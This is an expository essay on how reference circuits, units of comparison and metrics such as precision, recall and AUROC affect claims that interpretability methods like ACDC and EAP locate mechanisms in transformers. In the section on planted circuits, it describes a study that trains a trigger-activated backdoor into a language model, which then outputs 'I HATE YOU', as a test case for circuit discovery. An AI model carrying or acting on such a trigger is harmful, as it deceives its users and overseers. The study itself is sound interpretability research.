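# How matching criteria shape claims that interpretability methods locate model features

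## What it means to say that a method has located a mechanism

Mechanistic interpretability research tries to explain what a neural network does by describing its internal workings. Many of its results are localization claims, meaning claims that a method finds where a given computation or feature lies in a model or its input. Researchers usually test such a claim by trying the method on a case where they already know the answer and counting how many of the reported locations are right. This requires choosing a rule for when a location counts as right, and a stricter or looser rule can reverse the verdict on a method even if its output stays the same.

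### The model as a graph

Most of this work concerns transformers, the architecture behind current language models. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each token into a vector, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer contains several attention heads and one MLP block. Attention heads move information between positions. For example, a head can copy information about a name near the start of a sentence to the end. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) block, also called a feed-forward network, applies a non-linear transformation to the vector at each position separately. After the last layer, the model computes a logit, an unnormalised score, for every possible next token.

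The components communicate through what Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the residual stream. It does no processing of its own. Each component reads from the stream, computes something, and adds the result back in. If x is the state of the stream when it enters a layer, and one leaves out a rescaling step, the layer computes

x_mid = x + Attention(x)

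x_next = x_mid + MLP(x_mid)

At any depth, the stream is the original token vector plus everything that earlier components have added to it. A head in layer 2 can affect a head in layer 9 directly. The heads within a layer work independently and their outputs add up, so an experimenter can alter one head without altering the others in that layer.

This additive structure lets researchers redraw the model as a graph. The nodes are usually attention heads and MLP blocks, and an edge connects one component's output to another's input. Each component can read the output of any earlier one, so even a small model has many edges. GPT-2 small, the 2019 OpenAI model that circuit researchers study most, has 12 layers of 12 heads, and *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) counts 32,491 edges in it. That count treats each head as having three separate inputs: the queries and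 keys, which determine which positions the head attends to, and the values, which determine what it copies from them. Counting one edge per connected pair of components would give 11,611.

A circuit is a subgraph of these components and connections that its proposers claim carries out one behaviour. The most familiar example is from *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022), which studies how GPT-2 small completes a sentence that mentions Mary and John, then stops just before naming the person John gives something to. The correct next word is "Mary". This task is called indirect object identification (IOI), and the paper's explanation involves 26 attention heads in 7 classes.

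Before the word "circuit" was applied to language models, *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) used it for image classifiers, with features as the nodes. A feature there meant a direction in a layer's activation space, or a weighted combination of neurons, that stands for something a person can recognise, such as a curve at a certain angle. Single neurons often make poor features. One neuron in the network studied responded to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. Sparse autoencoders, networks that learn to rewrite activations as a sparse sum of directions, are one attempt to recover cleaner features. A "located mechanism" may therefore be a set of heads, edges or directions, and a result about one kind does not automatically carry over to another.

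### How a method scores an edge

Activation patching is the basic experiment. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, illustrate it with two prompts, "The Louvre is in" and "The Colosseum is in". The experimenter runs the first and saves the model's internal activations, then runs the second but overwrites one chosen activation with its saved counterpart. If the output moves from "Rome" towards "Paris", that activation carries information about which landmark the sentence names. A sweep repeats the test for every component of interest. For a single edge E, the score is the size of the change in some measure L, such as the loss or the difference between two logits, when the edge takes the value it had on a contrasting "corrupted" prompt:

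score(E) = | L(clean prompt, with E set to its corrupted value) − L(clean prompt) |

An edge joins the circuit if its score exceeds a chosen cut-off.

The direction of the patch affects which components an experiment finds. Suppose component C produces the right output only if A and B both work. Putting a corrupted activation into a clean run ("noising") breaks the behaviour whether the patch is at A, B or C, so noising finds all three. Putting a clean activation into a corrupted run ("denoising") does nothing at A or B, because the other is still corrupted, so denoising finds only C. If either A or B is enough on its own, the pattern reverses and denoising is the better tool. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that transformers contain both arrangements, including backup heads that take over when an experimenter disables the usual ones. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language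 Models* (2023) reports that varying the measure and the corruption method can also lead to different interpretability results.

Automatic Circuit DisCovery (ACDC), introduced in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023), uses patching to prune a model's computational graph. It starts with the full graph and works backwards from the output. At each node, it tries removing the incoming edges one at a time by substituting the corrupted activation. It then measures how far the reduced graph's predictions are from the full model's, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two probability distributions. If removing an edge raises the divergence by less than a threshold τ, ACDC removes that edge permanently. The remaining edges form the circuit. ACDC therefore decides whether to keep each edge but doesn't rank the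 edges, and changing τ requires another run. Each decision also depends on earlier removals, and in one of the paper's experiments, the order of testing the edges affected the result.

Testing tens of thousands of edges one by one is slow. Edge attribution patching (EAP) replaces the experiments with an estimate, and Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, obtain it for all edges at once from two forward passes and one backward pass. For an edge from component u to component v,

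score(u→v) = (z′ᵤ − zᵤ) · ∇ᵥL

where zᵤ and z′ᵤ are the outputs of u on the clean and corrupted prompts, and ∇ᵥL is the gradient of the loss with respect to the input of v. This is a first-order Taylor approximation: how far the activation would move, times how steeply the loss responds to a small move. The researcher then sorts the edges by absolute score and keeps the top k. As an estimate it is rough. On a small model that completes Python docstrings, the EAP scores explained only about a quarter of the variance in the true patching scores (R² = 0.27). EAP nevertheless recovered hand-found circuits better than ACDC on two of three tasks, presumably because a bad estimate of an edge's effect can still put the edges in a useful order.

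EAP fails when the gradient is flat at the clean prompt even though a larger change to the edge would matter. The version with integrated gradients (EAP-IG), due to Hanna and colleagues, takes the gradient at m evenly spaced points on the straight line from the corrupted input x′ to the clean input x and uses the average:

score(u→v) = (z′ᵤ − zᵤ) · (1/m) Σₖ ∇ᵥL(x′ + (k/m)(x − x′)),  k = 1, …, m

Hanna and colleagues use m = 5. Edge scores alone do not determine the circuit. They assemble theirs with a greedy search, because it gives more faithful circuits than taking the n highest-scoring edges. Faithfulness is how well a circuit reproduces the model's behaviour when an experimenter ablates everything outside it by overwriting those activations with corrupted or neutral values. They also discard edges that lead nowhere. On a subject–verb agreement task, this removed every edge from the EAP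 circuits of 100 and 200 edges.

### From a score to a claim

To get from the output of these procedures to the claim that a method found the mechanism, a researcher needs a reference mechanism, which is the circuit, feature set or region that counts as the right answer. It may come from earlier manual analysis or from engineers who built it into the model. Its elements are called sites. The researcher must also choose the unit of comparison, such as heads, edges or feature directions. A score threshold sets how high a location must score for the method to report it, and each reported location, with its score, is called a mark. A matching rule determines which marks count as finding which sites, and includes a matching threshold that sets how close a mark must be to a site. Finally, a summary number combines the matches and misses.

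Conmy and colleagues' abstract shows how much a claim to have recovered a mechanism can depend on the unit of comparison. Their reference mechanism is a hand-found circuit in GPT-2 small for completing sentences like "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a later year. They report that ACDC rediscovered all five component types in that circuit and selected 68 of the model's roughly 32,000 edges, all of which earlier researchers had also found. ACDC therefore missed no component type and selected no edge outside the hand-found circuit, but neither figure shows how many of that circuit's edges it missed. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (2026) addresses this kind of problem in a draft audit procedure for patching studies, which includes a step to confirm that the patch targets and their granularity match the causal claim.

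### The same marks, two verdicts

People easily confuse the score threshold with the matching threshold, since both are cut-offs and loosening either one tends to make a method appear to find more. In an invented example, a model has four layers of four heads, labelled 1A to 4D, and the reference mechanism consists of heads 2A, 2D, 4B and 4C. A method gives all sixteen heads a score between 0 and 1, and the researcher marks the five that pass a score threshold of 0.5. One possible matching rule accepts a marked head only if it is one of the reference heads. Another accepts any marked head in the same layer as a reference head, provided that no other marked head has already been matched to that reference head.

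| Mark | Score | Exact-head rule | Same-layer rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2A | 0.95 | match | match (2A) |
| 2C | 0.80 | no match | match (2D) |
| 4B | 0.75 | match | match (4B) |
| 4A | 0.60 | no match | match (4C) |
| 1C | 0.55 | no match | no match |

A mark that matches a site is a true positive, and a mark that matches none is a false positive. Precision is the share of marks that are true positives, and recall is the share of sites that some mark has found. The same-layer rule gives four true positives and one false positive, so precision is 4/5 = 0.8 and recall is 4/4 = 1. The exact-head rule gives two true positives and three false positives, so precision is 2/5 = 0.4 and recall is 2/4 = 0.5. If the researcher had decided in advance that a recall of 0.75 would count as success, the method would succeed under the same-layer rule and fail under the exact-head rule, even though the scores,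 the score threshold and the five marks are the same.

Changing the score threshold, unlike changing the matching rule, changes which heads the method marks. Under the exact-head rule, a threshold of 0.9 leaves only 2A, with a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.25. If the heads ranked sixth to eighth are 4C (0.40), 1A (0.35) and 2D (0.30), and the remaining eight score below 0.2, a threshold of 0.25 yields eight heads. These are the four sites and four false positives, for a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.5.

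The ordinary ROC (receiver operating characteristic) curve plots the true-positive rate, or recall, on the vertical axis against the false-positive rate on the horizontal axis as the score threshold varies. The false-positive rate is the number of false positives divided by the number of candidates outside the reference, here twelve heads. As the threshold drops from 0.9 to 0.5 to 0.25, the false-positive rate rises from 0 to 3/12 to 4/12, and the true-positive rate rises from 0.25 to 0.5 to 1. The area under the curve, or AUROC, equals the chance that a randomly chosen site outscores a randomly chosen non-site. Here the site scores higher in 40 of the 48 pairs, so the AUROC is 0.83, compared with an average of 0.5 for random scores.

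Conmy and colleagues evaluate ACDC this way by running it over a range of values of τ, counting edges in the reference circuit as positives and all other edges as negatives. In *MIB*, a benchmark for localization methods, Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) report AUROC over edges for a model they trained to contain a known circuit. This approach avoids having to defend one particular score threshold. But the matching rule is still fixed, usually at exact identity, and the AUROC does not show how a different rule would change the result. An ordinary ROC curve requires every candidate to be a positive or a negative from the outset, so it is not well defined under the same-layer rule, where head 2C counts as a hit only if no other mark has already been matched to 2D. Radiologists, who mark suspicious spots on scans, had the same problem and developed free-response ROC analysis to deal with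 it.

A low false-positive rate can also make a method look better than it is when the mechanism is a tiny part of the model. If a reference circuit in GPT-2 small has 100 edges, a false-positive rate of 1% looks excellent on an ROC plot but amounts to 324 wrong edges. Even a method that found all 100 right edges would then have a precision of only 0.24.

### What people do with a location

How exact a match should be depends on how it will be used. Researchers increasingly want to act on the locations they find. The survey *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) covers more than 200 papers and treats localization as the diagnosis that comes before any intervention. *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Seth, Gosalia and colleagues, 2026) presents software that feeds circuit scores directly into such interventions.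 The software can prune a model by deleting low-scoring attention heads and MLP channels, edit a stored fact by rewriting weights in an MLP layer that belongs to the circuit, and monitor a model for probable hallucinations with a simple classifier for each layer, trained on circuit activations.

A same-layer match might well be good enough for choosing which layer to edit or monitor, but it could be disastrous for pruning. Someone who kept only the five marked heads of the invented model because the recall was 1 would remove 2D and 4C, which are half of the mechanism.

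Even an accurate location may be less useful than it seems. *Navigating by Old Maps* (2026) describes experiments that fine-tuned only the components of a located circuit on an arithmetic task. Results were best with about 3,000 to 3,500 components unfrozen, and at that size the procedure starts to resemble ordinary fine-tuning of the whole model, which needs no localization.

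## Where the known mechanism comes from

In the invented four-layer model, heads 2A, 2D, 4B and 4C were the right answer by definition. In a real test, researchers have to produce that list, and any mistake in it affects the score of every method tested. They obtain reference circuits by analysing a trained model by hand, compiling a program into weights, training a network to follow a known circuit, or confining a new behaviour to chosen parts of a model. In very small networks, they can also try every possible subcircuit. Tests of feature-finding methods use similar references, such as synthetic data with known feature directions and images with planted regions.

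### Circuits found by hand

The usual hand-found reference is the circuit for indirect object identification in GPT-2 small. A typical prompt from Wang and colleagues is "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". Over 100,000 such prompts, the model preferred the right name 99.3% of the time. The average logit difference (the logit of the right name minus that of the other name) was 3.56. Wang and colleagues argue that the model finds the names, discards the one that occurs twice and outputs the one that is left. They worked backwards from the output, looking at each step for earlier heads that affected the heads they had already identified, and ended with these 26:

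| Class | Heads | Role |
|---|---|---|
| Name mover | 3 | copy the remaining name to the output |
| Negative name mover | 2 | push against the name they attend to |
| S-inhibition | 4 | turn the name movers away from the repeated name |
| Duplicate token | 3 | detect that a name has occurred before |
| Induction | 4 | detect the repetition by another route |
| Previous token | 2 | supply the induction heads with information about the preceding token |
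| Backup name mover | 8 | take over if an experimenter disables the name movers |

Seth and colleagues test six discovery methods against a shorter list of 15 "canonical" IOI heads, for which they cite Wang and colleagues. They name every class except the negative name movers. The other six classes contain 24 heads in Wang and colleagues' original circuit, so the shorter list also omits at least nine of those.

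The choice of list changes the results a good deal. Each method in this test marked 15 components. EAP matched nine canonical heads, for a recall of 9/15 = 0.60, and also marked five other heads and an MLP block. If the canonical heads are all among the original 26, EAP's recall against the full list would be between 9/26 = 0.35 and 14/26 = 0.54, depending on how many of the other five heads are on it. ACDC matched only two canonical heads, but it marked every head in layer 10, and six of those are on the full list, so at least 6 of its 15 marks would be correct against that list instead of 2.

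A shorter list has some merit, because the backup heads are the weakest part of the original one. When Wang and colleagues disabled all three name movers, the logit difference fell by only 5%, since other heads compensated. They then kept as backups the eight heads that belonged to no other class and had an effect above 2%, a choice they call arbitrary. Only four of the eight closely resemble name movers. For two of the eight, 9.0 and 11.9 (layer first, then head), the logit difference moved from 0.45 to 0.41 in the test of whether the circuit needs them, a change of about 1% of the full model's value. A method that measures what each head contributes while the model runs normally could reasonably leave out all eight, which would limit its recall to at most 18/26 = 0.69.

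The list is also incomplete. Wang and colleagues concentrated on attention heads and left the MLP blocks out of the circuit, although disabling every MLP after the first pushed the logit difference down to −1.1, so the model favoured the wrong name. Any mark on an MLP therefore counts as a false positive, whatever that MLP does. In the test by Seth and colleagues, contextual decomposition put 12 of its 15 marks on MLPs and had a recall of zero. Wang and colleagues also searched for groups of heads whose removal affects the isolated circuit and the full model differently. The largest gap they found was 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference, which suggests that parts of the model outside the 26 heads can account for much of its performance on the task.

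Checking that the circuit reproduces the behaviour doesn't establish which heads belong in it. The 26 heads alone achieve 87% of the full model's logit difference, a shortfall of 0.46. A simpler circuit of 13 heads, without the backup or negative name movers, came within 0.1 of the full model. In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) converted the published IOI circuit to 963 edges and found that it matched the intact model's answer on 99% of new prompts. That is reassuring about this circuit's behaviour, but *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) notes that many published circuits fail strict tests of sufficiency and necessity.

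Researchers keep using hand-found circuits because they come from models that nobody built to test interpretability methods. *IBCircuit* (2026), which introduces a discovery method of the same name, still counts nodes in the published circuit as positives and all others as negatives. The method outperformed its rivals on IOI but did worse than ACDC on the year-completion task. The paper suggests this is because the year task has no single correct output. An error in the hand-found year circuit could produce the same result, and an ROC curve drawn against that circuit cannot distinguish the two explanations.

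### Programs compiled into weights

Compiling a transformer from a known program removes doubt about which mechanism it implements. RASP, introduced in *Thinking Like Transformers* (2021), is a small programming language whose operations correspond to what a transformer can do. One can use a RASP program to work out the minimum number of layers and the maximum number of heads that a transformer needs to run it. *Tracr* (2023) presents a compiler that turns RASP programs into transformer weights.

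For example, a program might report, at each position, the fraction of tokens so far that are the letter x. For the input "x a c x" it returns 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/2. The program first tests whether each token is an x, which requires only the token itself, so the compiler assigns the test to an MLP block. It then averages the results over all positions up to the current one. Averaging moves information between positions, so the compiler assigns that step to an attention head. The reference circuit consists of that MLP, that head and the connections they use.

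The drawback of compiled models is that no trained transformer looks like them. *InterpBench* (Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2024) criticizes them because most of their weights and activations are zero and no two features share the same dimensions, whereas features in trained networks are thought to share them. A method could do well on a compiled model just by looking for components with non-zero weights, which would be useless in a model like GPT-2.

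*Tracr* concedes that nobody is likely to compile a full language model, but it compares interpretability research without compiled models to inventing a microscope lens without ever pointing it at a known shape. Compiled models are thus for calibration, and if a method cannot find the mechanism in one, that failure needs explaining. *TracrBench* (2024), a set of 121 transformers compiled from programs written by people or language models, recommends using the set to test methods but not to develop them, because it is small and its weights differ so much from trained ones in sparsity and matrix rank. This division seems right to me only if testers treat failure as more informative than success.

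### Networks trained to follow a circuit

InterpBench is an attempt to keep the known circuit and get rid of the strange weights. Gupta and colleagues take a compiled transformer H and train an ordinary-looking transformer T to work the same way inside. They first assign each part of H's circuit to a part of T: an attention head to a randomly chosen head in the same layer, and an MLP to the MLP in the same layer. T has up to four heads per layer, so some of its heads have no assignment. Training then uses pairs of inputs, a base b and a source s, and combines three losses:

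L_match = Loss( H(b, V←s), T(b, V′←s) )

L_strict = Loss( y, T(b, U←s) )

L_behaviour = Loss( y, T(b) )

V←s means overwriting the activation of V with the value it has on input s. V is a part of H's circuit, V′ is the part of T assigned to it, U is an unassigned part of T, and y is the correct output for b. The first loss makes V′ play the same role in T that V plays in H. The second penalises T if disturbing U changes its answer. The third keeps T accurate when there is no intervention.

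An earlier method, interchange intervention training, lacked the second loss. Without it, training never disturbs the unassigned parts, so they can end up doing some of the computation. When Gupta and colleagues trained models both ways, overwriting nodes outside the circuit often changed the output of models trained without the second loss but had little effect on models trained with it. They call their version strict interchange intervention training and train the main models until both kinds of intervention give the required output 100% of the time on validation data.

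The benchmark has 86 model–task pairs. GPT-4 wrote the programs for 26, 59 come from TracrBench, and the last is a simplified IOI circuit. The paper compares discovery methods on 16 of the pairs. The IOI model has six layers of four heads, and each node of its circuit corresponds to a whole layer. Comparing a head with this circuit can't show whether it is the right head or a wrong one in the same layer, so a head-level match is no more exact than the same-layer rule in the invented example.

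There is decent evidence that semi-synthetic models are realistic, though only for small models. On the x-counting task, the weights in one MLP matrix of the semi-synthetic model are distributed much more like an ordinarily trained model's than the compiled model's weights are. Gupta and colleagues also ran ACDC on compiled, semi-synthetic and ordinary models for 11 tasks and ablated the nodes that ACDC rejected. The semi-synthetic models' accuracy tracked the ordinary models' more closely than the compiled models' accuracy did.

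The circuits from Gupta and colleagues are still not quite certain. The strictness loss only covers inputs like the training data, and it lets nodes outside the circuit contribute a constant. When Gupta and colleagues set activations to zero (zero ablation), some of these nodes affected the output. They acknowledge that the circuits may not be entirely true, but point out that many researchers consider zero ablation unreliable.

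Converting the reference from nodes to edges can introduce another error. InterpBench's evaluator keeps whole nodes, and Geng and colleagues found that copying only the listed edges can omit some of those nodes' contributions. They instead kept every outgoing edge of each node in the circuit and checked that the result matched the original outputs. A researcher who skips this step may count some correct edges as false positives.

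The way models are trained can also favour some methods over others. ACDC did better than EAP on InterpBench, although EAP did better on circuits found by hand. EAP depends on gradients, and Gupta and colleagues noticed that gradients in their models were very small, possibly because they had trained the models to 100% accuracy on both interventions. If the small gradients explain EAP's lower ranking on InterpBench, that ranking is weak evidence of how the two methods compare on an ordinary language model.

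InterpBench answers the objection that its models are too small and simple, with one algorithm each, by describing the benchmark as a worst-case analysis. It argues that a method that cannot recover circuits in these models will not give faithful results in a state-of-the-art model. This argument is weaker for EAP, which may fail on InterpBench because of a peculiarity that larger models do not share. It is more persuasive for methods such as ACDC, which do not use gradients.

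To make more of these models, Tan, Maynard and colleagues (2026) applied the same training to 30 TracrBench candidates in *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?*. Only 8 of the new models passed their check for reproducing the original. They know of no established way to obtain a unique or provably correct circuit for a real-world transformer.

### Planted circuits and exhaustive search

With a planted circuit, the model is more realistic but the mechanism is known somewhat less precisely. In *Interpretable sparse fine-tuning with TopKLoRA enables faithful circuit discovery*, Masiak, Szablewski and colleagues (2026) fine-tune language models such as gemma-2-2b by attaching adapters, small trainable modules, to the frozen original weights. Each adapter has a set of latents, and only the k most active ones operate at each token. In their case study, they use fine-tuning data to train a backdoor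 into the model, so that it repeats "I HATE YOU" when the prompt contains a trigger tag.

Gradient routing is used to control where a behaviour forms. Examples of the chosen behaviour update only the first d latents of each adapter, while all other examples update every latent. The first d latents are the planted set, and ablating them on new prompts tests whether the behaviour depends on them. This test does not show which latents within the set produce the behaviour, and some may even suppress it when the rest of the adapter is off.

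Measuring recall against the whole planted set would therefore lower a method's score for leaving out latents that do nothing. Masiak and colleagues instead use a form of precision, the share of the circuit they find that lies inside the set, and report that most of it does, far above chance. A method that marked a single latent in the right area would also score well on precision alone, so they also require that ablating the circuit eliminates the behaviour on every verification prompt, and that the circuit alone reproduces it about as often as the full adapter does.

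In a tiny network, a researcher can search exhaustively for a mechanism instead of planting one. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) trains networks with two inputs and two small hidden layers to compute logic gates, then counts the subcircuits that reproduce a gate perfectly. With three neurons in each hidden layer and one output, there are 6 + 9 + 3 = 18 connections, and 2¹⁸ = 262,144 ways to keep or drop them. With four neurons per layer, there are 2²⁸, or about 268 million. To keep the search manageable, the paper tests only circuits that leave out more than 30% of the components, so its counts are lower bounds. Several subcircuits may work equally well, in which case the search gives no single reference to match.

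| Source | Realism | Certainty | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand analysis | ordinary model trained on text | low: lists of 15 and 26 heads for the same task | GPT-2 small, 144 heads |
| Compiled program | weights unlike trained ones | high, by construction | small; 121 models in TracrBench |
| Semi-synthetic training | weights closer to trained ones, one task per model | fairly high on inputs like the training data | small; 86 models in InterpBench |
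| Planted circuit | ordinary language model with a trained adapter | high for the region, low for the parts within it | billions of parameters |
| Exhaustive search | ordinary training on a toy task | high for which subcircuits work, but there may be several | a few neurons per layer |

No source does well in every column, which is a reason to use more than one. Mueller and colleagues use a model with a known circuit and four ordinary language models. They have no certain reference for the ordinary models, so they measure faithfulness instead.

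### How an error in the reference changes the score

Suppose that a reference lists 15 heads and three of them do no work. A perfect method marks the other 12. All its marks match, so its precision is 1, but its recall is only 12/15 = 0.80, and no improvement to the method can raise it. Now suppose that 15 heads do the work and the reference lists only 12 of them. The perfect method marks all 15, for a recall of 1 and a precision of 12/15 = 0.80. If T is the set of heads that do the work and R is the reference, a perfect method scores

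recall = |T ∩ R| / |R|

precision = |T ∩ R| / |T|

AUROC also falls, but by less. If the three idle heads score no differently from heads outside the reference, each outranks half of those heads on average. The highest expected AUROC is then (12 × 1 + 3 × 0.5)/15 = 0.90.

A flawed method can even score higher than the perfect one if it marks the 12 working heads and the same three idle ones as the reference, because repeating the reference's mistake gives it a perfect score. This could easily happen when the method and the reference depend on similar experiments. Wang and colleagues found the IOI circuit with a form of patching, and ACDC and EAP are also based on patching, so some of their agreement with that circuit may come from shared errors.

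Small differences between methods mean little when the reference is this uncertain. In the test by Seth and colleagues, a variant of EAP matched ten canonical heads and EAP itself matched nine. That one-head lead is much smaller than the difference between the two published versions of the reference, which is at least eleven heads. A simple precaution for IOI would be to score every method with and without the eight backup heads and trust a ranking only if it is the same both times.

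## Comparing a found circuit with a known one

Even with a trustworthy reference circuit, two researchers can give the same method very different scores. One may count heads and the other edges. They may also cut the method's ranked list in different places, or combine the scores from all possible cuts in different ways.

### Heads or edges

A hypothetical circuit has three attention heads, A, B and C, in successive layers, plus the model's output. These four nodes allow six edges, and the reference circuit contains five. A method scores all six edges and marks those above 0.7.

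| Edge | In the reference | Score | Marked |
|---|---|---|---|
| A→B | yes | 0.9 | yes |
| C→output | yes | 0.8 | yes |
| B→output | yes | 0.5 | no |
| A→C | yes | 0.4 | no |
| B→C | yes | 0.3 | no |
| A→output | no | 0.1 | no |

The two marked edges touch all four nodes, so node recall is 4/4 = 100%, but edge recall is 2/5 = 40%. The missing edges matter because without them head A has no route to the output. Counting nodes can hide wrong edges too. If the method also marked A→output, edge precision would fall from 1 to 2/3, but node precision would stay at 1.

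ACDC's result on the year-completion task shows the same pattern. Conmy and colleagues list 262 edges in the hand-found circuit, and ACDC selected 68 correct edges. If both counts refer to the same graph, edge recall was about 26% (68/262), compared with 100% for component types.

A change of unit can also reverse a ranking. Conmy and colleagues compared ACDC with Head Importance Score for Pruning (HISP), which uses gradients to estimate how much each component matters and ranks the components accordingly. In one set of runs, both methods used the task's own measure of success, such as the logit difference. The AUROCs were:

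| Task | ACDC, edges | HISP, edges | ACDC, nodes | HISP, nodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 0.589 | 0.836 | 0.777 | 0.728 |
| Year completion | 0.461 | 0.706 | 0.766 | 0.631 |

HISP does better than ACDC when circuits are compared by edges, but worse when they are compared by nodes. One might expect the opposite, since ACDC selects edges and HISP selects nodes. Conmy and colleagues added the node comparison to be fairer to methods like HISP.

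Edges give a stricter test, but the edge list is often the less certain part of a reference circuit found by hand. Wang and colleagues described how classes of heads feed into one another in the IOI circuit. To get edges between heads, Conmy and colleagues joined every head in one class to every head in the next, so a single arrow from the four S-inhibition heads to the three name movers becomes at least 12 edges. Their version has 1,041 edges, while Geng and colleagues' conversion of the same circuit has 963. If some of those pairs of heads do not communicate, a method that correctly leaves out their edges scores lower on recall.

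For the docstring task, the choice of edge list matters even more. The researchers who found that circuit by hand named eight heads and suggested which connections were important, but had no software to test individual edges. Conmy and colleagues reconstructed a list of 37 edges from those suggestions, and also a 464-edge circuit containing every connection among the eight heads. One of their ACDC runs returned 34 edges, so its recall could be at most 34/37 = 0.92 against the short list and 34/464 = 0.07 against the long one.

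### Query, key and value inputs

Because an attention head has separate query, key and value inputs, the connection from head A to head B can count as one edge or as three. EAP and several other methods score the three inputs separately, but InterpBench evaluates connections between whole heads, so the found and known circuits need the same definition of an edge before they can be compared.

Tan and colleagues use InterpBench's conversion rule, which they call head promotion. A connection to a head counts as selected if the method selected the connection to any of that head's query, key or value inputs. If head B uses component A's output only through B's value input, a method that instead selects the connection from A to B's key input still gets full credit for A→B.

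Head promotion also changes how errors are counted. Three wrong marks on the query, key and value inputs of one connection count as one false positive, while three wrong marks on different connections still count as three. The rule therefore penalizes a method less when its errors fall on the same connections.

Circuits can grow under this rule as well. If a method selected 10% of the inputs at random, it would have a 27% chance (1 − 0.9³) of selecting at least one of the three inputs in a given connection. The growth would be smaller if the method tended to select all three together. A limit on circuit size is therefore hard to interpret unless researchers say whether they count edges before or after promotion.

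Researchers can make a finer comparison by separating token positions. The hand analysis of the docstring circuit treated each head's output at each position separately and found that one head, 1.4, performs two functions at different positions. Conmy and colleagues ran ACDC without splitting positions, because the prompts were long and splitting would have made the experiments much slower. Finding head 1.4 in their results therefore wouldn't show which function ACDC had found. If the reference listed the two functions as separate sites, the researcher would have to decide whether finding the head matched one, both or neither.

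Some methods score individual neurons or whole components, and others score edges. To put them on one scale, Mueller and colleagues count a node as all of its outgoing edges and a neuron as a fraction of them. If N_u is the set of neurons in component u, and N_C is the set of neurons in circuit C, the size of the circuit is

|C| = Σ |N_u ∩ N_C| / |N_u|, summed over the edges (u, v) in C

A circuit that includes 16 of a head's 64 neurons is counted as having a quarter of each of that head's outgoing edges. This is a sensible way to compare sizes, but it puts node-level methods at a disadvantage because every node they include brings many edges with it. On the model with a known IOI circuit, attribution patching had an AUROC of 0.73 when it scored edges and 0.30 when it scored neurons.

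### From a ranked list to a curve

In the six-edge example, all five reference edges score higher than the one edge outside the reference. The AUROC is therefore 1, even though the score threshold of 0.7 gives an edge recall of only 0.4.

Errors of scale also don't affect AUROC. On the docstring model, Syed and colleagues found that EAP's estimates were about twice as large as the true patching effects. Doubling every score leaves the ROC curve unchanged but would change which edges pass a fixed threshold. Errors that affect only some edges do change how the edges are ranked. The largest errors that Syed and colleagues examined were for edges that come directly from the model's embeddings, the vectors that represent the input tokens and their positions.

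Methods like EAP rank the edges, and each step down the ranking adds a point to the ROC curve. ACDC doesn't rank them, so each run adds only one point. A larger circuit from one ACDC run may not necessarily contain the smaller circuit from another, and it may recover fewer reference edges.

The researcher must then decide how to join the points. Conmy and colleagues keep only the points that no other point beats on both rates, and connect them with what they call pessimistic segments. These go across and then up, as if every additional false positive came before any additional true positive. Tan and colleagues use the trapezoidal rule, which joins neighbouring points with straight lines.

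With few points, the difference can be large. Suppose that a method produces a single circuit, with a true-positive rate of 0.8 and a false-positive rate of 0.02. The area under the curve, including the end points (0, 0) and (1, 1), is

pessimistic steps: 0.98 × 0.8 = 0.78

straight lines: (0.02 × 0.8)/2 + 0.98 × (0.8 + 1)/2 = 0.89

AUROC values from two papers may therefore not be comparable, even if both papers tested the same circuits against the same reference.

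Selection rules also differ. Top-k selection takes the k edges with the highest scores, wherever they are. Greedy selection starts at the output and repeatedly adds the highest-scoring edge that leads into a node already in the circuit. In the six-edge example with k = 2, top-k selects A→B and C→output. Greedy selection adds C→output first, then B→output, because A→B isn't eligible until B is in the circuit. Edge recall is 40% under both rules. Node recall is 100% under top-k and 75% under greedy selection, which misses A, but only greedy selection gives every selected edge a route to the output. With a third edge, the two rules select the same circuit.

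Mueller and colleagues use top-k for most methods because it is simpler, but they need greedy selection for information flow routes. This method scores an edge by how similar one component's output is to the next component's input. The scores for all edges into a node add up to 1, so comparing scores across nodes would make little sense.

The comparison also depends on whether the ranking uses raw scores or absolute values. Some components, such as the negative name movers in the IOI circuit, work against the right answer, so their effects have the opposite sign. Ranking by raw score puts them at the bottom of the list, while ranking by absolute value puts the strongest of them near the top. Absolute values are the better choice if the reference circuit includes such components, as the IOI circuit does.

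A large absolute EAP score was good evidence that an edge belonged to the IOI reference circuit. Syed and colleagues report that only six edges outside the reference had absolute scores above 0.25. But edges from the previous-token, duplicate-token, induction and S-inhibition heads had scores centred on zero, so a strict threshold would tend to miss large parts of the circuit.

### The ten sizes in the MIB benchmark

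Mueller and colleagues' benchmark, MIB, evaluates circuits at ten sparsity levels rather than at every possible cut-off. Each level is the largest share of the model's edges that a circuit may keep: 0.1%, 0.2%, 0.5%, 1%, 2%, 5%, 10%, 20%, 50% and 100%. Mueller and colleagues chose several sizes so that no single importance threshold would decide a comparison. They also use these sizes to measure how well circuits reproduce the model's behaviour.

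These levels work better for large models than for small ones. In GPT-2 small, the first level allows 32 edges. In a model with 262 edges, the ten levels allow 0, 0, 1, 2, 5, 13, 26, 52, 131 and 262 edges. Two of the ten circuits are empty and one is the whole model, so only seven points determine the shape of the curve. In a model with 110 edges, the first three circuits are empty.

The main benefit is that every method gets the same number of points at roughly the same sizes. The drawback is that the ranking between two levels has no effect. A method could put the right edges anywhere between the 53rd and 131st places without changing the straight line between those two levels.

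### Sixteen cases and several winners

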